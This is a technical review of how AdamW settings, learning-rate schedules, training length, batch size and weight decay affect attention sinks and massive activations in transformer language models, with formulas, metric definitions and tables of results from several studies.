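# How optimizer, weight decay, learning rate and training data affect attention sinks and massive activations

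## Attention sinks, massive activations and how each is measured

An attention sink is a token, usually the first one in a text, that receives a large share of the attention in a transformer language model regardless of the token's meaning. A massive activation is a single number in the model's internal representation of a token that is orders of magnitude larger than the numbers around it. The two tend to occur on the same token, but some training choices, including weight decay, strengthen one and weaken the other, so it is safer to treat them separately.

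Massive activations make low-precision arithmetic harder, because a number format with few digits has to cover a handful of huge values along with the ordinary ones. Software that saves memory by discarding old tokens usually has to keep the sink token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects many such practical cases from more than 200 studies.

Sinks form during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The instruction tuning that later turns a model into a chatbot leaves them mostly unchanged. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found a sink in 99.02% of the attention heads of LLaMA3-8B before instruction tuning and in 98.85% after it. Of the four models they compared, Mistral-7B changed the most, from 97.49% to 88.34%. Studying what makes sinks grow or shrink therefore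 requires pretraining models from scratch, changing one setting at a time.

### What happens inside a transformer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In a typical model with 7 billion parameters, $d$ is 4,096. Each of the $d$ slots is a channel. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream:

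$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $F_i$ is the $i$-th block, and RMSNorm rescales the block's input to a standard size by dividing it by its root-mean-square value:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

(A learned gain for each channel usually follows the normalization.) Most large language models put the normalization in front of the block, a layout called pre-norm. The block's input therefore has a standard size, but its raw output is added directly to the stream, so the stream can grow without limit. If a block in layer 2 adds 3,000 to some channel, that 3,000 is still there in layer 20 unless another block adds something close to −3,000.

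An attention block contains several heads, 32 of them in the typical 7B model. From each token's normalized vector a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of token $t$ and all tokens before it, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights:

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad i \le t$$

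The head's output for token $t$ is the average of the values, weighted by $A_{t,i}$. The attention is causal because $i \le t$, so no token can draw on later tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the context is relevant. Su and colleagues describe this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks, in which the sink token receives the excess attention.

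There is decent experimental support for the idea that sinks depend on attention weights having to add up to 1. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with sigmoid attention, which doesn't have this constraint, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%. They had to rescale the sigmoid weights to compare the two. The massive activations also disappeared, and the validation loss hardly changed (3.70 against 3.73). When they added normalization back to the sigmoid version, sinks returned in 30.24% of heads.

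The training objective is next-token prediction. For a sequence of $C$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=2}^{C} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and the sequences come from packing: the developers join all documents end to end, with a marker at each boundary, and cut the result into chunks of equal length. A chunk can therefore begin anywhere, in the middle of a sentence as easily as at the start of a document.

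### Why the first token

Under the causal rule, the first token can attend only to itself. A softmax over one score is always 1, so the attention block mixes in nothing from other tokens and applies the same linear map to this token's vector in every text. Its vector at every layer therefore depends only on which token it is. The first position is also the only one that every other token can attend to. The model never has to predict the first token, because the sum in the loss starts at $t=2$. Packing puts an arbitrary token there, so its meaning carries little useful information.

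Tests with unusual inputs support this. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed nearly every possible token at the first position in seven open models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary developed massive activations there, but rarely did at later positions. The exceptions are delimiters such as full stops and newlines, which regularly develop them at later positions too. In early layers these delimiters attend mostly to themselves, much like a first token. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens instead of language and still found sinks in 91.23% of heads.

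Repeating a single token 64 times completely removed the sinks in the LLaMA and Mistral models. These models have no separate vector for each position, so a token that attends only to copies of itself averages identical values and gets the same value back. Every copy therefore ends up with exactly the same hidden state as the first. All 64 copies then carry massive activations, but attention spreads out among them and no sink forms. GPT2-XL does learn a vector for each position, and 62.28% of its heads kept their sink.

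### How a massive activation can produce a sink

Sun and colleagues traced the chain in detail in LLaMA 2 7B. It starts in one early feed-forward block, the fourth of the model's 64 blocks. Feed-forward blocks of this type (SwiGLU) compute two projections of the input and multiply them entry by entry, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the few channels that matter, the output is approximately

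$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a very large number, and $s$ is a direction that these channels nearly share. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$. The first token has a lot, because the fixed linear map of the earlier attention steers it there, and so the few channels shoot up together and in nearly constant proportion to one another. The values then sit in the residual stream through the middle of the network until a block near the end cancels them.

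The trigger may be as simple as the value of one input channel to the feed-forward block. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that this channel controls whether the block's output shows massive activations, which appear once the channel's value is high enough (or low enough, depending on the model). The channel stays the same for a given model. The two accounts are consistent if $s$ lies mostly along one coordinate axis, though that is an inference from their results and neither paper depends on it.

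RMSNorm then normalizes the vector before the next attention block. Suppose the vector has 4,096 channels, with one entry of 3,818 and every other entry of size 1. After RMSNorm, the large entry is 64, the maximum possible ($\sqrt{4096}$), and the others are 0.017. The entries that distinguished this token from others are now almost zero, so the result is nearly the same vector every time. Tripling the large entry would change little, because it would stay at 64 while the others fell from 0.017 to 0.006. Beyond a certain size, increasing a massive activation therefore adds little to a sink.

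Every head computes its key from this near-constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens point towards this key, which produces a sink. The sink results from the key's direction rather than its length. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens but make a much smaller angle with the queries. The first token's values are also short, so the attention it receives adds little to the head's output.

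Preventing the massive activation in a trained model can eliminate its sinks, but a model trained without standard normalization can form sinks with much smaller activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3-8B adds to the first token. The massive activation failed to form, and the share of heads with a sink fell to zero in layers where it is normally 85% to 100%. Sun and colleagues trained a model from scratch with the normalization replaced by DynamicTanh, a squashing function that acts on each entry separately. Its largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in their standard model, yet 61.0% of its heads had sinks, compared with 46.0% in the standard model.

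The two results are compatible. In a trained model, the keys and queries have adapted to the huge value and stop working as before when it is removed. A model that could not form massive activations during training develops sinks through another mechanism. So sinks in pre-norm models usually form through massive activations, and the first experiment shows that a given model can depend on them, but a training change that shrinks massive activations need not shrink the sinks.

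### Counting sinks

Researchers usually report one sink ratio per model, which is the percentage of heads across all layers that have a sink. The two main studies of training choices define the ratio slightly differently.

Gu and colleagues compute the average attention that position $k$ receives from the tokens able to attend to it, in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}$$

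A head has a sink at position $k$ if $\alpha_k > 0.3$. Their headline figure uses $k=1$, so it counts only sinks on the first token. They measure it on 100 sequences of 64 tokens with no start-of-text token.

Sun and colleagues divide by $T$ at every position and accept a sink anywhere in the first half of the text:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,k}, \qquad \text{sink if } \max_{1 \le k \le T/2} \alpha_k > 0.3$$

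The second paper also uses 64 tokens. For the first token the two averages are identical, so any head that passes the first test on a given text also passes the second, and the second ratio is always equal or higher. The second measure is stricter for later positions because it averages over all 64 tokens, including those that come too early to attend to the position. Only 33 tokens can attend to position 32, so a sink there needs an average of 0.58 from those 33 to reach 0.3 overall. The difference between the measures matters most when a training change moves the sink off the first token, because the first measure then drops towards zero while the second may barely change. This is one reason to be careful when comparing figures across the two papers.

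The length of the text has to stay fixed too. Suppose a head has no preference at all and spreads its attention evenly. The first token gets all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and so on, which gives

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

For a head that spreads its attention evenly, this is 0.07 at 64 tokens, far below the threshold of 0.3, but 0.52 at 4 tokens. Such a head would count as having a sink in any text of nine tokens or fewer. Gu and colleagues observed the same tendency in real models, where the ratio falls as the text gets longer. They chose 0.3 because it is strict without being very sensitive to length, and they don't claim that it is the right value in principle.

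A threshold also hides how strong each sink is. With a threshold of 0.3, a head that gives the first token 31% of its attention counts the same as one that gives it 99%. If many heads are close to the threshold, a small shift in their attention can look like a large change in the model.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also use the 0.3 threshold but report the share of heads for each layer. Su and colleagues compare the total attention a token receives with the average total over all tokens, and cite a threshold of 1,000 times the average from earlier work. Because each token's attention weights sum to 1, that average is always 1, and a token in a 64-token text can receive at most 64. None of the models in the two main studies could therefore have a sink under this threshold at their test length.

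### Measuring massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the first systematic definition of a massive activation, which is an entry whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's vector. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest reaches 7,000, with a median around 0.3. The second condition can exclude models that have fairly large values. For example, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of 132 and a median of 0.719 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a ratio of about 184, so it fails the second condition. Its ten largest values are all above 120, which differs from the pattern where a couple of values are far larger than the rest.

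A yes-or-no rule is of limited use for comparing training runs, and the experiments report continuous measures instead. Sun and colleagues give the largest absolute value. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) uses the ratio of the largest value to the median, taken for each layer and averaged over inputs. Gu and colleagues plot the norm ratio, which is the length of the first token's vector divided by the mean length of the other tokens' vectors. Some studies use kurtosis, a standard statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

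$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j - \bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

It is 3 for a bell curve, and for a vector with one dominant entry it approaches the number of channels.

The same change can look very different depending on which of these measures is used. The table shows their values for artificial vectors of 4,096 channels with one large entry, assuming that every entry in the other tokens' vectors is the same size as the ordinary entries in these.

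| Vector | Largest value | Largest ÷ median | Norm ratio | Kurtosis (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry of 100, the rest of size 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.9 | 2,100 |
| One entry of 3,818, the rest of size 1 | 3,818 | 3,818 | 60 | 4,100 |
| One entry of 11,454, the rest of size 1 | 11,454 | 11,454 | 179 | 4,100 |
| One entry of 7,636, the rest of size 2 | 7,636 | 3,818 | 60 | 4,100 |

Kurtosis is good at detecting a dominant entry but nearly useless for measuring its size. The largest value gives the size but doesn't show whether that entry dominates the rest of the vector. In the last row, it doubles only because the whole vector has doubled in scale, a difference that RMSNorm would remove before the next block received its input. This makes the maximum alone ambiguous in experiments on weight decay, which acts on the scale of the weights. A ratio would be more informative.

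A high kurtosis across channels, computed after averaging each channel's magnitude over many tokens, may reflect outlier channels. These channels have large values for many tokens, which is different from a massive activation on one token.

### AdamW and the two main testbeds

Nearly all the experiments start from the same optimizer, AdamW. At step $s$ it takes the gradient $g_s$ of the loss with respect to a weight $W$ and updates two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

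$$m_s = \beta_1 m_{s-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_s, \qquad v_s = \beta_2 v_{s-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_s^2$$

Then it changes the weight:

$$W_s = (1-\eta\gamma)\,W_{s-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_s/(1-\beta_1^s)}{\sqrt{v_s/(1-\beta_2^s)}+\epsilon}$$

The optimizer applies this update to each weight separately. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. It normally rises from zero during a short warm-up, then declines slowly along a cosine curve. Dividing by the square root of $v_s$ makes a weight with consistently tiny gradients move about as far as one with consistently large gradients. The setting $\beta_2$ determines how many past steps the average of squared gradients effectively covers, roughly 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999, and $\beta_1$ does the same for the average gradient. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The factor $(1-\eta\gamma)$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight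 slightly at each step, whatever the gradient.

The shrinkage depends on the product $\eta\gamma$, so an experiment that changes only the learning rate also changes how fast the weights decay, and doesn't fully isolate the learning rate's effect.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from two sets of training runs on LLaMA-style models with pre-norm and RMSNorm. The Pile is a mix of web pages, papers, books and code, and DCLM is a filtered web dataset.

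| | Gu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 60M, not counting embeddings | 7B |
| Layers / channels / heads | 10 / 768 / 8 | 32 / 4,096 / 32 |
| Training data | 5B unique tokens from the Pile | DCLM |
| Training length | 20,000 steps of 1M tokens | 100B tokens (stated) |
| Context length | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Schedule | 100 warm-up steps, cosine | 2,000 warm-up steps, cosine to a tenth of the peak |
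| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Baseline loss | 3.73 (validation loss) | 10.1 (perplexity) |
| Baseline sink ratio | 18.18% | 46.0% |
| Baseline largest activation | norm ratio plotted instead | 3,818 |

Sun and colleagues train with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. In the smaller testbed, the model trains for 20,000 steps of 1M tokens each, a total of 20B tokens, or about four passes over its 5B unique tokens.

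The gap between 18.18% and 46.0% can't be attributed to the training recipe, because the models also differ in size by a factor of more than 100. When Gu and colleagues trained a model with 1B parameters, its sink ratio was 45.11%. Each baseline is useful mainly for comparison with other runs in the same study.

Sun and colleagues also report the token budget of the larger testbed inconsistently. The main text gives 100B tokens, but the appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2M tokens, which makes 10B. A missing zero in the number of steps would explain the difference. The warm-up length supports this explanation, because 2,000 steps would be 4% of a 50,000-step run but 40% of a 5,000-step run, which would be very unusual. Nothing else in the paper settles which figure is right. Comparisons between the paper's runs should hold in either case, since the runs share a recipe. But if the appendix is right,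 they all describe a 7B model very early in training, with much of each run spent in warm-up.

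## Learning rate, schedule, batch size and training length

A higher peak learning rate usually leaves a model with more attention sinks, up to a point. This is partly because sinks take time to form, and a low learning rate slows down everything the model learns. It is harder to tell how much of the effect remains after accounting for slower training.

It is easy to confuse the peak learning rate with its decay, with the number of steps, and with the product of rate and steps, because changing one often changes another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual cosine schedule, with $T_w$ warm-up steps out of $T$ in total, as

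$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t - T_w}{T - T_w}\right)\right)$$

The average learning rate over the decay is halfway between the peak and the minimum. If the minimum is close to zero, the learning rates of all the steps add up to about half the peak times the number of steps. This sum is roughly how far a weight could move if every gradient pushed it in the same direction. Doubling the peak or the number of steps doubles the sum, and removing the decay nearly doubles it. Two runs with the same number of steps but different peak rates therefore also differ in their amount of training.

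### Holding rate times steps constant

In Gu and colleagues' default run, sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1B to 2B of the run's 20B tokens and long after the 100-step warm-up. The sink ratio then keeps rising. With lower learning rates, the loss falls more slowly and the sinks appear later.

To test whether this delay fully explains the effect, Gu and colleagues trained some low-rate runs for more steps, keeping the product of peak learning rate and steps at 8, as in the default run. In other runs, they lowered the rate without adding steps. The table lists all seven runs, with token counts and these products calculated from their settings.

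| Peak learning rate | Steps | Tokens processed | Rate × steps | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 10B | **8** | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 20B | 16 | 32.23% | 3.70 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ (default) | 20,000 | 20B | **8** | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 20B | 4 | 11.21% | 3.78 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 40,000 | 40B | **8** | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 20B | 2 | 2.90% | 3.92 |
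| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 80,000 | 80B | **8** | 6.29% | 3.67 |

Among the four runs with a product of 8, the sink ratio still falls from 23.44% to 6.29% as the learning rate decreases. Gu and colleagues conclude that small learning rates slow the emergence of sinks and weaken them.

Slower training explains most of the drop in the sink metric when the learning rate is halved, but much less when it is quartered. At 20,000 steps, halving the default rate lowers the metric by 6.97 percentage points, and doubling the steps recovers 5.60 of them (80%). Quartering the rate lowers it by 15.28 points, and training for four times as many steps recovers only 3.39 (22%). The evidence for a separate effect of the learning rate therefore comes mostly from the lowest rate. At half the default rate, the gap that remains after doubling the steps (16.81% against 18.18%) is about one head, because the model has only 80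 heads and each accounts for 1.25 points. Each setting has a single figure with no error range.

The matched runs differ in more than learning rate. The 80,000-step run goes through the same 5B tokens about sixteen times, compared with twice for the 10,000-step run, and this repetition may have made its sinks rarer. Total weight decay is about the same in all four runs because it depends on the same product. Validation loss improves from 3.79 to 3.67 as the sinks become rarer, so poor training does not explain the change.

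### Batch size

Changing the batch size had no clear effect on the sink ratio. Gu and colleagues found ratios of 16.45%, 17.19%, 18.18% and 16.19% with batches of 0.25M, 0.5M, 1M and 2M tokens, and the gap between the highest and lowest is equivalent to fewer than two attention heads.

The other settings, including the number of steps, stayed fixed, so the run with the largest batch processed 40B tokens and the run with the smallest processed 5B. The largest batch gave a lower validation loss (3.68 versus 3.92) but no more sinks, which suggests that the number and size of the updates matter more here than the number of tokens in each update.

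The result doesn't show the effect of batch size when the total number of tokens is fixed, as it usually is for developers. In that case a larger batch means fewer steps, and sinks were less common with fewer steps in the learning-rate experiment.

### The effect reverses at high rates

Sun and colleagues varied the peak rate in their 7B model over a factor of 16, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed.

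| Peak learning rate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ (default) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

As the learning rate increases, sinks and massive activations both rise and then fall. From the default rate to twice that rate, the sink ratio still rises but the largest activation barely changes. At the highest rate, both are more than a fifth below their peaks. Perplexity there is 10.2, only slightly worse than at the default rate, so the drop probably isn't due to a badly damaged model.

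Sun and colleagues did not train longer at low learning rates, so the rising half of the curve reflects both a direct effect of the learning rate and slower training. The falling half is harder to attribute to slow training. Gu and colleagues saw no reversal, but their highest learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁴ and their model is over 100 times smaller than Sun and colleagues' model, so the turning point could lie outside the range they tried.

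A third set of runs gave more erratic results. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.4B parameters on 20B tokens at three closely spaced learning rates, and measured sinks on the first token using Gu and colleagues' metric. They trained a standard model, one whose loss leaves out the prediction made at the start-of-text token, one that reserves a fixed set of channels for the first position, and one with both changes.

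| Sink ratio at a peak rate of | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 54.11% | 67.97% | 33.24% |
| No loss at the start token | 50.56% | 54.92% | 57.31% |
| Channels reserved for the first position | 71.27% | 74.68% | 76.38% |
| Both changes | 71.77% | 74.88% | 76.97% |

In the standard model, the ratio halves between learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. If this is the same reversal that Sun and colleagues found, it comes at a lower rate and is much steeper. In the modified models, the ratio rises gently with no reversal. The standard model's average score on six benchmarks kept improving as the learning rate increased, from 52.26 to 53.38 to 54.03, so the highest rate didn't damage the model.

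The drop at 5 × 10⁻⁴ may have more to do with timing than with the learning rate itself. Peng and colleagues show that a model of this size hasn't finished forming its sinks after 20B tokens. If sinks are spreading quickly when training stops, a small delay can greatly change the final count. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show how much of the drop is noise.

### Decay and warm-up

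Sun and colleagues also trained a model with the minimum learning rate raised from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the rate does not fall after warm-up.

Disabling the decay raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 56.8% and lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 2,870, but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. Sun and colleagues list this change among the "favorable" configurations, which is odd given the worse perplexity. The run with a peak learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ also has a perplexity of 10.7, but its sink ratio is only 31.8%, so models with the same perplexity can have very different sink ratios.

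Removing the learning rate decay also increases the total movement of the weights. The average rate after warm-up is 55% of the peak in the default run and 100% in the constant run. It is fairer to compare the constant run, at 3 × 10⁻⁴, with the decayed run that peaks at 6 × 10⁻⁴, because that run's average rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Run | Average rate after warm-up | Final rate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
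|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 3 × 10⁻⁴, decayed (default) | 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peak 6 × 10⁻⁴, decayed | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Constant 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.8% | 2,870 |

By this comparison, total movement accounts for about half of the increase in sinks and hardly any of the fall in the largest activation. The smaller activation seems to be associated with a high learning rate at the end of training, but the evidence is from two runs. A checkpoint from just before the learning rate decay would be needed to tell whether the decay makes massive activations grow or merely lets existing growth continue.

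This question matters in practice because many developers no longer use cosine decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes warmup-stable-decay as the new standard for large-scale pretraining. The learning rate rises over the first 1% to 5% of steps, stays at its peak for most of the run and falls quickly over the last 10% to 20%. Sun and colleagues' constant-learning-rate run resembles a warmup-stable-decay run stopped before the decay. If the resemblance holds, models trained on this schedule should have many sinks and moderate massive activations until the decay begins, and the decay would then change both. This is a guess from one run, and there doesn't appear to be a controlled study of sinks under this schedule.

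The evidence on warm-up is thinner still. Neither of the two main studies varied its length.

### Training for longer

More training produces more sinks in every study that measured it. What happens to massive activations is less clear.

When Sun and colleagues doubled the training budget from 100B to 200B tokens, perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5 and the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. The sink ratio can rise while the largest activation shrinks because RMSNorm makes sinks insensitive to the exact size of a large activation. For example, in a vector of 4,096 channels where all entries but one have size 1, RMSNorm reduces those entries to 0.017 if the remaining entry is 3,818, and still reduces them to 0.035 if it is 1,848.

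Peng and colleagues compared sink ratios after 20B and 100B training tokens. The ratio rose from 36.33% to 76.58% in models trained with a start-of-text token, and from 10.34% to 79.89% in models trained without one. The start token more than tripled the sink ratio at 20B tokens but made little difference at 100B, so a comparison at 20B tokens alone would overstate its lasting effect.

The same problem may affect the 7B experiments. The unfinished 20B-token models saw about 15 tokens per parameter, and Sun and colleagues' 7B baseline saw about 14 (or about 1.4 if the step count in their appendix is correct). The baseline was still gaining sinks, as the 200B-token run shows. At this stage, a setting that only speeds up sink formation looks the same as one that increases the final number of sinks. Gu and colleagues' small model saw over 300 tokens per parameter, although many were repeats.

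Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, show the timing in more detail. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted sink heads in checkpoints of three openly released models. A head counts as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times a uniform baseline. On the 256-token test sequences, that is very roughly a tenth of the head's attention, so the percentages aren't comparable with those from studies that use the usual, stricter threshold of 0.3.

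Pythia 1B, a model from EleutherAI, has no sink heads at 1.1B training tokens. The share of heads that are sinks reaches 11% at 6.3B tokens, 30% at 21B and 58% at the end of training, at 300B. Sink heads appear later in OLMo 1B, which has none at 52B tokens, 7% at 117B and 70% at 264B. In OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, the share rises gradually and passes 50% at about 419B tokens.

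The jump in OLMo could have been fairly gradual, although Xu calls it a sharp phase transition, because the two checkpoints are 147B tokens apart, half of Pythia's entire training run. Xu also treats Pythia and OLMo as a comparison of training data, but the models differ in architecture and come from separate projects, so other parts of the recipe could be responsible. It is safer to conclude that models of similar size can form their sinks at very different times, even when both train with about 2M tokens per step.

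Sinks also appear long after some useful abilities. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, are present in OLMo after 23B tokens, less than a tenth of the tokens it takes for most of its sinks to appear. A model evidently doesn't need widespread sinks to learn this kind of copying. Some early induction heads later turn into sink heads.

Reports differ on where sinks form first. Xu finds them first in the middle of the network, and never in the bottom two layers. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle-to-late layers of a model with the Pythia 410M architecture. Peng and colleagues say sinks build up from the bottom layers, but their numbers don't fit this well. After 20B tokens, the top 8 of their model's 24 layers have a sink ratio of 49.68%, while the average for the 16 layers below works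 out to about 30%.

### Massive activations during training

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* provides the most detailed record of massive activations during training. It covers nine Pythia models, from 14M to 12B parameters, over 143,000 steps. For each layer, it measures the ratio of the largest activation to the median, averaged over ten text samples.

Massive activations are absent at the start of training. In the middle layers, where they become largest, the ratio rises steeply at first, then more and more slowly, and is still rising when training ends. In the first few and last few layers, it peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. At the end of training, the highest ratio is 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model.

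One formula fits both patterns:

$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

The logarithm produces the slow climb and the exponential produces the decline, at a speed set by $\lambda$. The researchers fit the five constants separately for each layer, and the average $R^2$ is 0.984. Such a close fit is not very surprising, because the curves are smooth and the formula has five free constants.

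The paper's formula implies that values in the middle layers would eventually peak, although the paper suggests that they would keep rising if training continued. The curve has a peak whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, at the point where $\lambda x \log x = 1$, and the paper reports that $\lambda$ always takes a value that allows one. The middle layers may not have reached their peak by the end of training.

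The researchers also tried to predict the constants from the model's architecture. This worked well for the long-run level $K$ ($R^2 = 0.847$) but failed for $\gamma$ ($R^2 = 0.056$ at best), which most affects when the peak comes. They suggest the timing may depend on optimization or data order. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, but the Pythia checkpoints can't isolate its effect because the rate falls as training proceeds.

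These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that the largest activation was half as large in the longer of their two runs. But the measures differ, and a ratio to the median can rise while the largest value falls if the median falls faster. The Pythia study also follows single runs through time, whereas Sun and colleagues compare the final states of two runs, each with its own schedule. Reporting both the largest value and the median at every checkpoint would show whether the results really disagree.

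### Why larger steps might favour sinks

No experiment has established why a higher learning rate leads to more sinks. Peng and colleagues make a relevant argument, but they use it to explain the first token's large vector and don't apply it to the learning rate.

Suppose a training update changes a token's vector $x$ by a small amount $\delta x$. RMSNorm removes any change in length, so only the sideways part $\delta x_\perp$ matters, and the normalized vector moves by approximately

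$$\frac{\delta x_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where $r(x)$ is the root-mean-square value by which RMSNorm divides. An ordinary token with $r = 1$ feels the full change. A token with one entry of 3,818 among 4,096 has $r \approx 60$ and feels a sixtieth of it. Its direction hardly moves from one update to the next, so attention heads throughout the network have a steady target.

This argument may extend to the learning rate, though that is conjecture and fits the data only partly. Larger updates disturb every vector more, so a stable target would be more useful and would require a larger activation. In the 7B model, the largest activation does grow with the learning rate up to 3 × 10⁻⁴, but then it levels off and shrinks. The run without decay fits even less well, because it has the largest updates at the end of training but a smaller activation than the default. The argument also does more to explain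 why a massive activation would survive training than why one would arise, since gradient descent doesn't optimize for future stability.

Another possibility, also speculative, is that random weight movement matters. If gradients push a weight in the same direction at every step, it travels a distance proportional to $\eta N$, where $N$ is the number of steps. If the pushes have random signs, its typical distance from the start is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{N}$. Gu and colleagues' control equalizes only $\eta N$, so random movement is 2.8 times as large in the matched run at 8 × 10⁻⁴ as in the one at 10⁻⁴.

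Random movement tends to make weights larger. RMSNorm fixes the size of a head's input, so larger query and key weights produce larger differences between attention scores, which the softmax turns into more concentrated attention. For example, if the last of 64 tokens scores the first token 3 higher than all the others, the first token receives 24% of its attention. If the query and key weights both grow by 22%, the difference becomes 4.5 and the share 59%, so a head with a mild preference for the first token would now count as having a sink.

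The seven runs in the learning-rate table fall in order of $\eta\sqrt{N}$, except that two runs tie, with ratios of 11.21% and 6.29%. This is weak support, because any rule that gives the learning rate more weight than the number of steps would order them about equally well. The batch-size result is also compatible, because AdamW divides each step by the typical size of the gradient. As long as noise dominates the gradients, the random part of the movement is therefore about the same for any batch size.

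Random movement explains the larger model's results less well. Doubling the number of steps raises $\eta\sqrt{N}$ by 41%, about as much as raising the peak rate to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. The 7B sweep suggests a sink ratio of around 49% at that rate, but doubling the steps gave 63.3%. Random movement also doesn't explain why sinks become rarer at a peak rate of 1.2 × 10⁻³. Measuring the query and key weights in Gu and colleagues' four matched runs would be an easy first test of the explanation.

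## Weight decay

In most experiments, moderate weight decay increases the share of attention heads with a sink, even though it shrinks the query and key weights, which should make attention more even and sinks rarer. Only decay strong enough to ruin the model removes sinks. By contrast, in the one controlled comparison that measured massive activations, the largest was three times as large without decay as with it.

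### L2 penalties and AdamW

The name "weight decay" covers two methods. The older one adds an L2 penalty to the loss, which grows with the sum of all squared weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \gamma \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The penalty adds $2\gamma W$ to the gradient of each weight $W$, which pulls $W$ towards zero. AdamW leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies each weight directly by $(1-\eta\gamma)$.

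Under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay are the same apart from a factor of two. They differ under Adam because Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the part from the penalty, by that gradient's typical recent size. If one weight has gradients ten times as large as another's, the penalty shrinks it about ten times more slowly, whereas AdamW shrinks both by the same fraction.

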